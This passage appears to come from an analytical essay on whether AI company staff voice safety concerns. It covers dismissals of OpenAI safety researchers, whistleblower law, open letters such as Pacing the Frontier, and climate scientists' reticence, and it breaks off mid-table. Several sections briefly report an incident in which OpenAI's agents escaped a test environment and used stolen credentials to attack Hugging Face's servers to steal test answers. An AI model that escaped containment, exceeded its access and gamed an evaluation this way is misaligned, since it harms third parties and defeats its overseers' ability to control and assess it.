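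Restrictions on publishing affected staff who had no plans to leave. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on research about AI's risks, Fortune (2024) reported that August. Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing for human-level AI, left OpenAI in October after more than six years. He said the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research, according to a later Fortune (2024) report. He also hoped people would believe his warnings more readily once he had left, because they often dismiss warnings from the industry as hype. That complicates Soares's advice, because an employee who speaks up may lose influence inside the company and still gain little credibility outside it.

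In April 2024, OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling superintelligent systems, for leaking. Early in 2026 it fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to the radio station KFGO. Her objection concerned a product and the safety of children, so the case has little to do with extinction. But as in later disputes, the company gave a reason unrelated to the objection, and outsiders had no way to check it.

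### Three dismissals in 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to examine the incident, with Korbak as the technical contact. METR published its findings in late August.

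On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators more access. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October, and a week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say they acted in good faith and within the company's norms at the time. Each also described on social media the reason OpenAI had given.

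| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details and nothing in writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company intellectual property, and he removed sensitive details from documents first |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported the accidental click within minutes |

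The three also deny leaking to The Information, a news site that published an article on 1 September about a technique behind one of OpenAI's models. They say the article damaged their own work to persuade companies not to build models whose reasoning people cannot monitor. They complain of rumours inside the company, including one about a memo to the board that nobody had raised with them.

OpenAI, however, said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told NPR that each had broken its rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, one of its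 research leaders strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

OpenAI has not said what the information was or who received it, and without those details both sides have a case. A company has good reason to be strict about an executive's email, and Wang agrees that she opened a message she should not have seen. But if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI dismissed him for how he did a task it had given him, without telling him what he had done wrong. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face, which is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard in the meeting.

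Both accounts could also be partly true. Employers sometimes overlook a broken rule when they like the person who broke it. Finding out whether OpenAI was selective in this way would require knowing how it treated other staff who handled information similarly but had worked less with outsiders. The July letter took its slogan, "pacing", from Wang, who had coined the term for slowing development so that safety can catch up. But 394 OpenAI employees signed that letter, so signing it cannot have been enough to get someone dismissed.

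The three researchers say the dismissals have frightened their former colleagues. Wang put it most strongly, writing that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside groups "could be next". The three had worked with these colleagues until the week before and were presumably still hearing from some of them, but they were also in a dispute with the company, and evidence of a frightened workforce helps their case. Forlini describes continuing controversy inside OpenAI, so the staff have not all gone silent. Nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's employees, or a count of the concerns they raised, from before and after the dismissals.

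Even if OpenAI's version is entirely correct and three people broke important rules, the dismissals could still discourage other staff from talking to outsiders. An employee who knows exactly what the three did can avoid doing it and keep talking to METR, but one who knows only that three colleagues who dealt with outsiders lost their jobs might cancel her next call with an evaluator. The most important disagreement here is therefore about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says its policies were clear, whereas Korbak and colleagues say the company was making up the rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. They ask OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside organisations, which would reduce the fear with little downside, whichever side is right.

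### People who leave no record

Cases like these show that speaking up can harm the person who does it, at least at OpenAI, but a worried researcher can't use them to estimate her own risk. Suppose 100 people at a company are worried, ten of them speak up, and the company dismisses one of the ten. The dismissal makes the news, but not the nine who spoke and kept their jobs or the 90 who said nothing. A newspaper reader could not distinguish this company from one where two people spoke up and one was dismissed, although the risk to a speaker is 10% at the first and 50% at the second.

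The 90 people who stayed silent are harder to interpret, because nobody knows how many of them are afraid. If everyone at a company were too frightened to speak, nobody there would be dismissed for speaking out. OpenAI's long list of public disputes could mean that it treats critics worse than its rivals do, or that its staff are more willing to criticise it. Reporters are also more likely to hear about a dismissal at OpenAI, because it is one of the most closely watched companies in the world.

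Informal penalties are even harder to count than dismissals, which have a date and usually an official explanation. A researcher whose manager stops asking for her opinion may not know whether it had anything to do with what she said at a meeting.

Companies could answer some of these questions by surveying staff anonymously about whether they had held back a safety concern in the past year and why. The survey could list disagreement, money and futility as possible reasons, as well as fear. Asking the same questions at several companies would help to show whether the Anthropic employee was right that blunt talk has worse consequences elsewhere.

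### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws address formal penalties, but in 2024 they offered little protection to the signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter. Federal labour regulators had restricted non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements, but mainly to protect workers' right to organise. A California law protected people who disclosed workplace conduct they had reason to believe was unlawful, such as harassment. Neither clearly covered someone who wanted to say that a company was building a legal product recklessly.

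California has since gone further with SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. The law forbids companies to retaliate against certain employees who report that their work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if it breaks no other law. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had narrowed the group of people it protects and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it does not cover an engineer on another team who happens to find a problem.

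The law also limits protection to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to deal with the problem. It does not list private evaluators such as METR, or journalists. So even if the three researchers' account of their dismissals is accurate, their contacts with outside organisations would be hard to bring under this law.

There is no equivalent federal law, and in August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen the proposals before it. They are advocates, but their description of the gap matches the complaint in the 2024 letter. Congress seems in no hurry to pass AI laws in general. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that in mid-September Congress had three other AI bills before it or on the way, including one to ban superintelligence,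 with no timetable for a vote on any of them.

The European Union's rules are broader in some respects. Its 2019 directive on whistleblowers covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, and in some circumstances it protects people who go to the press. The EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Since the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, a report that a company had skipped this work could qualify. Someone who reported only a general fear that AI will end badly would not be protected, because they would not be alleging a breach. The directive is also of limited use to most people in this section, who work in California or, like many of Google DeepMind's staff, in London.

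Even under a good law, an employee has to show why she lost her job. When the company gives another reason, as OpenAI did with the executive who opposed the erotica plan, Sayidali and colleagues think almost nobody can prove retaliation. A law can ease this by making the employer prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. It can do much less about the problem Nanda described, because a senior manager who comes to see safety researchers as troublemakers and stops listening to them has not dismissed anyone or broken any contract.

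## Open letters: who signs, and under what conditions

A worried employee who doesn't want a dispute with her employer can still sign a letter that someone else wrote. She shares the exposure with hundreds of other signatories and leaves a dated public record. That record shows only what she was willing to say publicly at the time, and her private view may be stronger or weaker than the letter's.

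Since 2023, organisers have collected signatures for four prominent letters about advanced AI, with different requests and different rules about who could sign.

| Letter | Request | Signatories | Identity rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Open to anyone; more than 1,100 at launch | Names; stricter checks after false ones appeared |
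| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | Experts and public figures, including the heads of three frontier companies | Names, which organisers confirmed by email or personal contact |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Ban superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Open to anyone; 134,015 at a later count | Names; apparently lighter checks through one partner site |
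| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Develop international tools for slowing automated AI development if necessary | Staff of AI companies; 1,134 on launch day | Names or "Anonymous", with employer |

### Signing without agreeing

Staff at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risk, wrote the first letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), with advice from Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. The signatories called on laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, and on governments to step in if the laboratories would not. Their reasons ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

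Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies were among the first to sign the Future of Life Institute's open letter, according to Fortune (2023). Pranksters also added people who had never signed, after someone shared the letter on social media before its release date, as the institute admitted in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). The institute now checks email addresses, filters out duplicates and has a person review each signature.

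Even a genuine signature could mean less than it seemed to. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, including nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, and got 37 responses, 21 of them through conversations.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One person had not read the whole letter. The signatories wanted to get companies, regulators or the public to pay attention, and many of them were worried about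 misinformation, unemployment or careless engineering.

Anyone who took the list of signatories as a count of people afraid of extinction would have greatly overestimated their number. Researchers who hide their worries make a field look calmer than it is, but here people signed a letter that expressed more alarm than they felt. Social pressure doesn't seem to be the reason, or at least Struckman and Kupiec don't list it among the motives. The signatories agreed that AI companies were moving too fast, and this was the letter available to sign.

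Baeza-Yates also said that, "given the main signatories", the letter could have an impact on the public. Famous names encouraged him because they made the letter more likely to work, and he didn't mention needing protection. A threshold model wouldn't distinguish him from a researcher who was afraid to sign until enough others had.

Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". A company that delayed a model could cite the letter and look responsible instead of slow. Another signatory, the technology executive Alessandro Perilli, doubted that anyone with a chance of building human-level AI would let a group of researchers get in the way.

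The sample is small, and signatories with reservations may have been more eager than others to explain themselves. The interviews also included only people who had signed, so they provide no evidence about researchers who wanted to sign but were afraid to.

### A sentence that company leaders would sign

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In the preamble, the organisers wrote that people can find it "difficult to voice concerns" about the worst risks. They hoped the statement would lower this social barrier by creating common knowledge of how many experts were concerned.

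They kept the statement short for a related reason. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that a long statement can bury its main message and that people "might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). Sam Altman of OpenAI had criticised the pause letter for lacking technical nuance about where to pause. He signed the new one-sentence statement, which had no technical content, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

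These leaders signed the statement that was only about extinction rather than the pause letter, which mentioned propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control. If they had mainly been afraid of looking foolish, the pause letter should have been easier to sign. The most likely explanation is that the statement didn't require them to do anything. Meyer suspected that they liked it because it included no concrete action that could limit their future options, which would be a competitive motive. But a person can also sincerely believe that AI might cause extinction and that a six-month pause would do nothing to prevent it.

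The statement may have helped less powerful people more. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, had avoided criticising companies while he worked at Google, which he left the month before he signed. A junior researcher who repeated the statement in June 2023 could say she was agreeing with Hinton, Bengio and the chief executive of OpenAI. Some of her colleagues would still have disapproved. The linguist Emily Bender dismissed the statement by contrasting the real harms companies were doing with "Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

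The organisers also made it slightly awkward not to sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* listed the companies whose executives had signed and added that Meta's leaders had not.

### A ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* made a much stronger request. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The organisers again said they wanted to create common knowledge, this time of opposition to a rush to superintelligence.

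The list was politically broad. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, alongside Harry and Hinton. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of the month, according to the Future of Life Institute, and the total later passed 134,000. Some signed through Eko, a campaigning site that seemed to check identities less and protect privacy more, as plex noted in the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). We can't infer much about AI researchers from the total, since most signatories presumably don't work in the field.

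Very few signatories of the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement came from the frontier companies. A month after its launch, the Future of Life Institute counted six current staff at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI among the signatories (*Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement*, 2025). It found none at Meta or xAI and no leaders from any of the five companies, though the chief executive of the Chinese company z.AI had signed.

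The fifteen people who signed are a tiny share of the three companies' staff, but few letters are riskier for an employee to sign than one asking to ban the product their employer is trying to build. Some employees, like Neel Nanda in his argument with Nate Soares that year, thought a ban was the wrong policy. Others may have wanted to sign but been afraid, though nobody asked them why they had not signed.

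### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* is a request that 1,134 employees of AI companies made to the US government on 28 July 2026. They wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. Industry, governments and society might need more time to deal with the risks and strengthen oversight. But competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and the world has no means of slowing everyone together.

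The signatories asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not specify the tools or ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that some experts had in mind something like nuclear arms control, in which each side accepts limits and can verify that the other is complying.

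Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, The Decoder reports. The signatories include Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies after it appeared, according to Notebookcheck. Altman was not on the launch-day list, but he said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

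Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. The attack made loss of control easier to imagine, and probably easier to mention at work. The government had also become unpredictable. In the previous two months it had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and had delayed the full release of one of OpenAI's. A company facing that unpredictability has a commercial reason to prefer agreed international rules, whatever its leaders think about extinction.

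Critics immediately pointed to commercial motives. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes a former Microsoft executive, Steven Sinofsky, who wrote of the companies' leaders that "They could just stop." Others suspected established companies of wanting rules that would keep out new rivals. The signatories had addressed Sinofsky's point in the letter, writing that a company slowing down alone would lose ground to the others. We would expect leaders held back by competition to say this, but it is also a convenient excuse for leaders who don't intend to slow down, and we can't tell from the letter which explanation is true.

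Four days earlier, Microsoft had led an open letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It attracted 235 companies, and OpenAI signed later. Anthropic did not sign and published its own position (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). A company's endorsement is partly a business decision, so the signatures of individual staff are better evidence of what people in the industry think.

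The word "pacing", which Jasmine Wang coined, was also a deliberate choice. Anthropic had used almost the same language in June, when it argued that the world lacked the tools to pace the automation of AI research. The idea dates back to at least 2023, when OpenAI said that "at some point" the most advanced developers might need to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The pause letter quoted that sentence and added, "That point is now." When OpenAI endorsed the 2026 letter, it said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

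### Who signed without a name

A GitHub copy of the list from launch day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), contains 867 named and 267 anonymous signatures. Each anonymous entry shows an employer, so readers can count them by company.

| Employer | Signatures | Anonymous | Share anonymous | Estimated share of staff who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% | 3.3% |
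| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% | no estimate |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% | no estimate |

Google's signatories were about twice as likely as OpenAI's to withhold their names. If anonymity reflects how risky people think it is to sign openly, the risk seems higher at Google. That would make sense, because OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter and Google apparently did not. However, Anthropic's and Meta's figures don't fit this explanation well. Anthropic's chief executive had signed, but its staff still chose anonymity more often than OpenAI's did. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained on the day of the launch that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", yet Meta's share of anonymous signatories is among the lowest. That share would have been higher than Anthropic's, though, if just four of the 51 people at Meta who gave their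 names had withheld them.

People also have reasons for anonymity unrelated to their colleagues. They may dislike seeing their names in the news, or expect abuse from strangers online. A foreign employee might not want to petition the government that decides on her visa. The distinction between named and anonymous signatories also isn't always clear. The 867 names include Roon, a well-known pseudonym of an OpenAI employee, who said he signed with his real name but that the organisers preferred the pseudonym.

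The larger problem, as with counts of dismissals, is that the table leaves out anyone who was too frightened to sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), a commentary by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, xAI is the one company conspicuously missing. Its staff may have been afraid, unconvinced or never asked.

The estimated shares of staff in the last column come from Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reprints. On the evening of the launch, Trask searched the letter's website for each company's name and divided the matches by the company's number of employees on LinkedIn. Both numbers are rough. LinkedIn's count omits people without a profile and includes some who have left, and a name search can count one person twice, for example the engineer who appears as "Google DeepMind, Google".

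Google's 1.9% is the least reliable of the three figures. The list groups Google DeepMind with the rest of Google, including a signatory who works on security for its cloud business, but Trask divided by 10,219 people, roughly the size of Google DeepMind alone. The true share is therefore probably lower for both Google DeepMind and Google as a whole. These errors are unlikely to explain why Anthropic's share is three times OpenAI's.

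About 90% of Anthropic's staff had not signed a letter that their chief executive had signed, so fear of annoying him can hardly have been the reason. Some presumably hadn't heard of the letter, disagreed with it, or thought one more name would make no difference. The same reasons, rather than fear, must explain many of the missing names at OpenAI and Google.

### What stronger wording would have cost

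Mowshowitz thought the letter was close to the best possible compromise between what a text says and who will sign it. If the organisers had made it any stronger, important people would have dropped out. He picked out three choices that kept them in:

- The signatories asked for preparation, so someone who thought it was too early to slow down could still sign.
- They wrote of "pacing", and avoided "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown".
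- They did not spell out how bad the worst outcome could be.

Soares went through the text clause by clause and called it "decent by the standards of 2024" but too soft. The opening says AI could create a dramatically better future but that this is not guaranteed. Soares compared this to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge is likely to collapse beginning a joint statement by promising better commutes. He also thought "emerging risks" was ambiguous, because the public would think of models that break into other companies' computers, while many signatories meant machines that replace humanity. He would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

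Mowshowitz preferred Soares's version of that clause but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatories. He agreed that the phrase about risks was ambiguous, but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and correct. Soares was glad that the letter existed and assumed that companies' communications staff had fought over the wording. The two agreed about what the text left out but disagreed about whether getting more signatories justified the omission.

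Suppose 60 of a laboratory's 100 staff would sign a request to prepare for a slowdown, 20 of those would sign a request to slow down now, and five would sign a request for a ban. An organiser who wants a long list will choose the first request and get 60 names. Readers learn that at least 60 people want to prepare, but not that 20 of them want to slow down now. If the organiser chose the ban instead, readers would learn about the five and might wrongly conclude that the other 95 are content. An organiser could avoid both problems by offering all three texts and letting each person sign the strongest one she accepts.

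The real letters fit this pattern. In 2025, 15 staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the call for a ban. In 2026, the milder letter had 1,054 signatures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on its first day. We can't credit the whole difference to the wording, because AI had advanced, the Hugging Face attack had happened, senior leaders had signed and people could sign anonymously. Nanda, who had refused to call for a ban, signed the 2026 letter by name and wrote that having the option to change pace was "obviously good". We would expect this if he sincerely disagreed with a ban, but also if he was afraid to sign something stronger.

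The wording concealed disagreement among signatories, which is visible in their own comments. Seventy of the launch-day signatories added one. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". According to The Decoder, his colleague Joshua Achiam did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Another OpenAI employee said on social media that they did not favour stopping.

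At least two signatories thought the situation was far worse than the letter suggests. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning about catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there and had signed the letter six weeks earlier, backed him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%, according to Fortune (2026).

Careful wording protects signatories only if other people repeat it. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) wrongly reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI down. Euronews' *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026) made the same mistake in its headline. An engineer who signed because the request was mild may have found that her relatives, and perhaps her manager, thought she had called for a slowdown.

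### Old opinions, new opinions and safe signatures

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A letter can do this without changing anyone's mind. An OpenAI researcher who would support a slowdown if rivals joined in may have suspected that people at Anthropic felt the same. Now they can see each other's names on the statement. The 267 anonymous signatures are less useful for this because they don't show who signed.

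Many of the people on the list already held these views. Schulman, Amodei and at least three other senior signatories had signed the statement on extinction in 2023. Two of those three, Anca Dragan and Dawn Song, were then professors at Berkeley, and by 2026 they were vice-presidents at Google and Meta. The names of their new employers made the list look more surprising than it was. Matthew Rahtz, who published an article about a sense of unease in 2017, signed as an engineer at Google.

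Some people had also changed their minds, or at least become more worried. Rahtz wrote that the recent pace of progress "has been a shock", even after three years of measuring what AI can do. Another signatory, Geoff Penington of OpenAI, used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but now half wished they were harder. Mowshowitz, who did not sign because the letter was for company staff, wrote that until the Hugging Face attack he would have opposed a forced slowdown as premature.

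The third possibility is that signing had become safe. It probably carried very little social risk at Anthropic, which had made a similar argument in June and whose chief executive signed. Staff who joined him may have gained some approval. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that fear had kept anyone quiet or that signing took courage. Stephanie Chan of Google mentioned in her comment that prominent leaders, including Hassabis, had publicly supported the ability to slow down. She may have cited them as evidence or as reassurance.

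The 51 people who signed by name at Meta took more of a risk, since their chief executive was attacking this kind of talk in the press the same day. Even they had some protection, because Meta's chief scientist had also signed. If employees only followed the chief executive's lead, we would expect almost none of them on the list.

Signing dates would help separate the three possibilities. If most people signed in the week after the attack, the attack probably changed their minds or gave them an excuse to speak. If they signed within hours of their leaders, safety is a better explanation. But the published list can't be in signing order, because it begins with the most prominent people and puts nearly all the anonymous ones at the end.

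The number of signatories rose from 1,134 on launch day to 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison recorded it. So about six in seven of these people had signed by the end of the first day, before most of the press coverage and perhaps before they knew that their company would endorse the letter. They did not wait to see how the public reacted, though they may have waited to hear which colleagues were signing, since the letter had circulated privately before it came out. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own company, is missing from the launch-day copy but had signed by August.

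Signing is also more attractive if someone in power might listen. A reader of Mowshowitz's post who sometimes talks to policymakers thought such letters were very useful, because policymakers know they can't judge the technology themselves and a public signal from experts gives them "cover" to act. Another reader was doubtful, arguing that a staff letter works when it puts pressure on managers, as when OpenAI's employees demanded Altman's return. This letter, the reader said, was addressed to a government that does not want to share control of a military technology. The reader compared the signatories to the physicists who petitioned against nuclear weapons but had little influence over what they had built.

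## How other sciences, and machine learning itself, changed their norms

Scientists in other fields have also had to decide whether to voice an alarming view and whether to hold back work that might be dangerous. Some made these choices decades ago, so we know more about what happened next, and climate scientists can check old warnings against later measurements.

### Recognition and boundaries

In the 1950s the American sociologist Robert Merton argued that the main reward in science is recognition from other scientists. A scientist gives her findings away by publishing them, and colleagues reward her with citations, prizes and eventually jobs. *The reward system of science* (2017) summarises Merton's view that these rewards go to people who follow the norms of science. One norm is organised scepticism, which means doubting claims until the evidence is good enough. A researcher who dismisses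 talk of extinction may therefore feel she is being a good scientist, and her colleagues may think better of her for it.

Merton also noticed that famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. This gives them an advantage when they take up a disreputable subject, because colleagues will at least read what they write.

Scientists can also deny someone recognition altogether by treating their work as outside science. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, called this boundary-work. Scientists emphasize different features of science depending on which rival activity they want to set it apart from. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, for example, described science as useful and based on observed facts when he contrasted it with religion, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when he contrasted it with engineering.

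Anatomists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh used boundary-work against phrenologists, who claimed to read character from bumps on the skull. The philosopher William Hamilton challenged George Combe, a leading phrenologist, to produce one practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on the theory. Combe replied that the experts could not judge it fairly because most had already expressed contempt for it, and he compared himself to Galileo. He failed to get a chair at the university, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. Scientists did not accept Combe as a colleague, but they did take some phrenological ideas into physiological psychology.

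Critics of AI risk made much the same demand as Hamilton when they asked for a real expert who shared the worry. Machine learning researchers accepted parts of AI safety but left out extinction, much as the physiologists used ideas from phrenology while excluding the phrenologists. But phrenology was wrong, and the anatomists were right to keep it out. Combe may have been right that the experts were prejudiced, but their prejudice was not evidence for his theory.

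Boundary-work can also protect scientists from blame. In 1982 some American officials wanted to restrict scientific communication because they thought the Soviet military was exploiting American research. A National Academy of Sciences panel replied that basic research at universities had contributed very little to the problem, but argued in the same report that basic research was essential to America's technological lead. An AI researcher might similarly tell a funder that her work will transform the economy and tell a worried journalist that it is only mathematics.

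Gieryn does not accuse such people of bad faith. Both of the panel's claims could be true, since basic research can take years to find a use. But scientists stand to gain from emphasising one or the other on a given occasion, so it can be hard to tell sincere belief from self-interest, even in one person's statements.

### Reticence among climate scientists

James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, testified in a lawsuit that car manufacturers had brought against California's air regulator. He had said that sea level would probably rise by more than a metre this century if greenhouse gas emissions kept growing. The manufacturers' lawyer challenged him to name a glaciologist who publicly agreed. Hansen (2007) recalls in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* that he could not do so on the spot, although he had sensed deep concern in conversations and emails with the relevant scientists.

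This resembles Stuart Russell's report that senior AI researchers were more worried in private than in public, and it has the same weakness, since Hansen was an advocate describing unnamed colleagues. But Hansen also had some independent evidence. In the late 1980s, after Hansen told Congress that human-made warming had begun, the journalist Richard Kerr reported on a meeting of climate scientists in Massachusetts. Participants told Kerr that in a secret ballot most of them would say the warming was probably there. They were bothered that a scientist was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". Kerr's article was headlined "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat". A friend from Hansen's home town read it and concluded that other scientists had shown Hansen to be wrong, so their reluctance to speak had looked like disagreement.

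A scientist may hold back because the evidence seems good enough for a private bet but too weak for testimony to Congress. Hansen thought that fear of losing funding also played a part. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer had warned that warming could break up the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise sea level by several metres. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative, and he believed that cautious scientists did better at getting grants. After he published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his research and criticised parts of the paper. The department may have been punishing him for raising the alarm, or may have thought the paper was poor. Hansen admits that he could not see how to prove that scientists were being reticent.

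Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, compared forecasts with what had happened and interviewed scientists who worked on ozone and on the Antarctic ice. They concluded that climate scientists tend towards "erring on the side of least drama", meaning they are more willing to predict too little change than too much.

One reason is that false alarms can be embarrassing. In January 1992 NASA scientists found high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical over the Arctic, and in February they warned that an ozone hole could open there that spring. The rest of the winter was warmer than they expected, and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused NASA of crying wolf, and a scientist at another government agency implied it was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had a complete story. But the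 science behind the warning was sound, and after the unusually cold winter of 2010–11 an Arctic hole did open, comparable to some over Antarctica.

Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told researchers that scientists' best guesses about climate change were often bleaker than the figures in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC assesses climate research for the world's governments. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two of its reports, thought scientists had become more cautious after the fossil fuel industry vilified Ben Santer, the lead author of a chapter in the 1995 report.

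Scientists have resisted dramatic ideas even when no industry or political party cared, so attacks from outside cannot be the whole explanation. In the 1980s many geologists objected to the theory that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs. A palaeontologist involved in the debate said his colleagues preferred explanations that satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment". Brysse and colleagues think scientists value restraint so highly that a frightening conclusion feels unprofessional to them. Statistical conventions add to this caution because they guard more strictly against seeing an effect that isn't there than against missing a real one.

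People with these habits may be completely sincere. A scientist who demands more evidence for an alarming result than for a reassuring one would express the same views in an anonymous survey as she does in public. Her standards could still come partly from what her profession admires. An AI researcher might similarly ask for more evidence that a system is dangerous than that it is safe, without ever worrying about her reputation.

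### How mild were the forecasts?

In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range left out the possibility that ice sheets would flow into the sea faster in future, because the available models could not predict it. The report included a warning about the omission, but many journalists and members of the public took the range as a full forecast. Several of the chapter's authors later told Brysse and colleagues that the projection was the best judgment they could make at the time. Other scientists criticised it as too cautious, so understatement can also damage a reputation.

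Brysse and colleagues suspect that groups are more prone to understatement than individuals, because a group has to find words that everyone accepts. Organisers of open letters on AI face a similar problem when they soften a text to keep more signatories. *Evolution of 21st Century Sea Level Rise Projections* (2018), which uses a database of published forecasts, gives the idea some support. It reports that the upper projections in individual studies are generally higher than the IPCC's. The paper suggests that consensus may favour caution, but also that the studies and the IPCC may have defined an upper projection differently. For example, one might give the level with a 5% chance of being exceeded and another the level with a 1% chance.

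Many climate scientists reject the broader claim that their field underestimated climate change. When a New York Times article made that claim in 2019, several criticised it in Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*. Later comparisons reported in Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* and in Slangen (2022) also found that some forecasts had done well.

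| IPCC report | Projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
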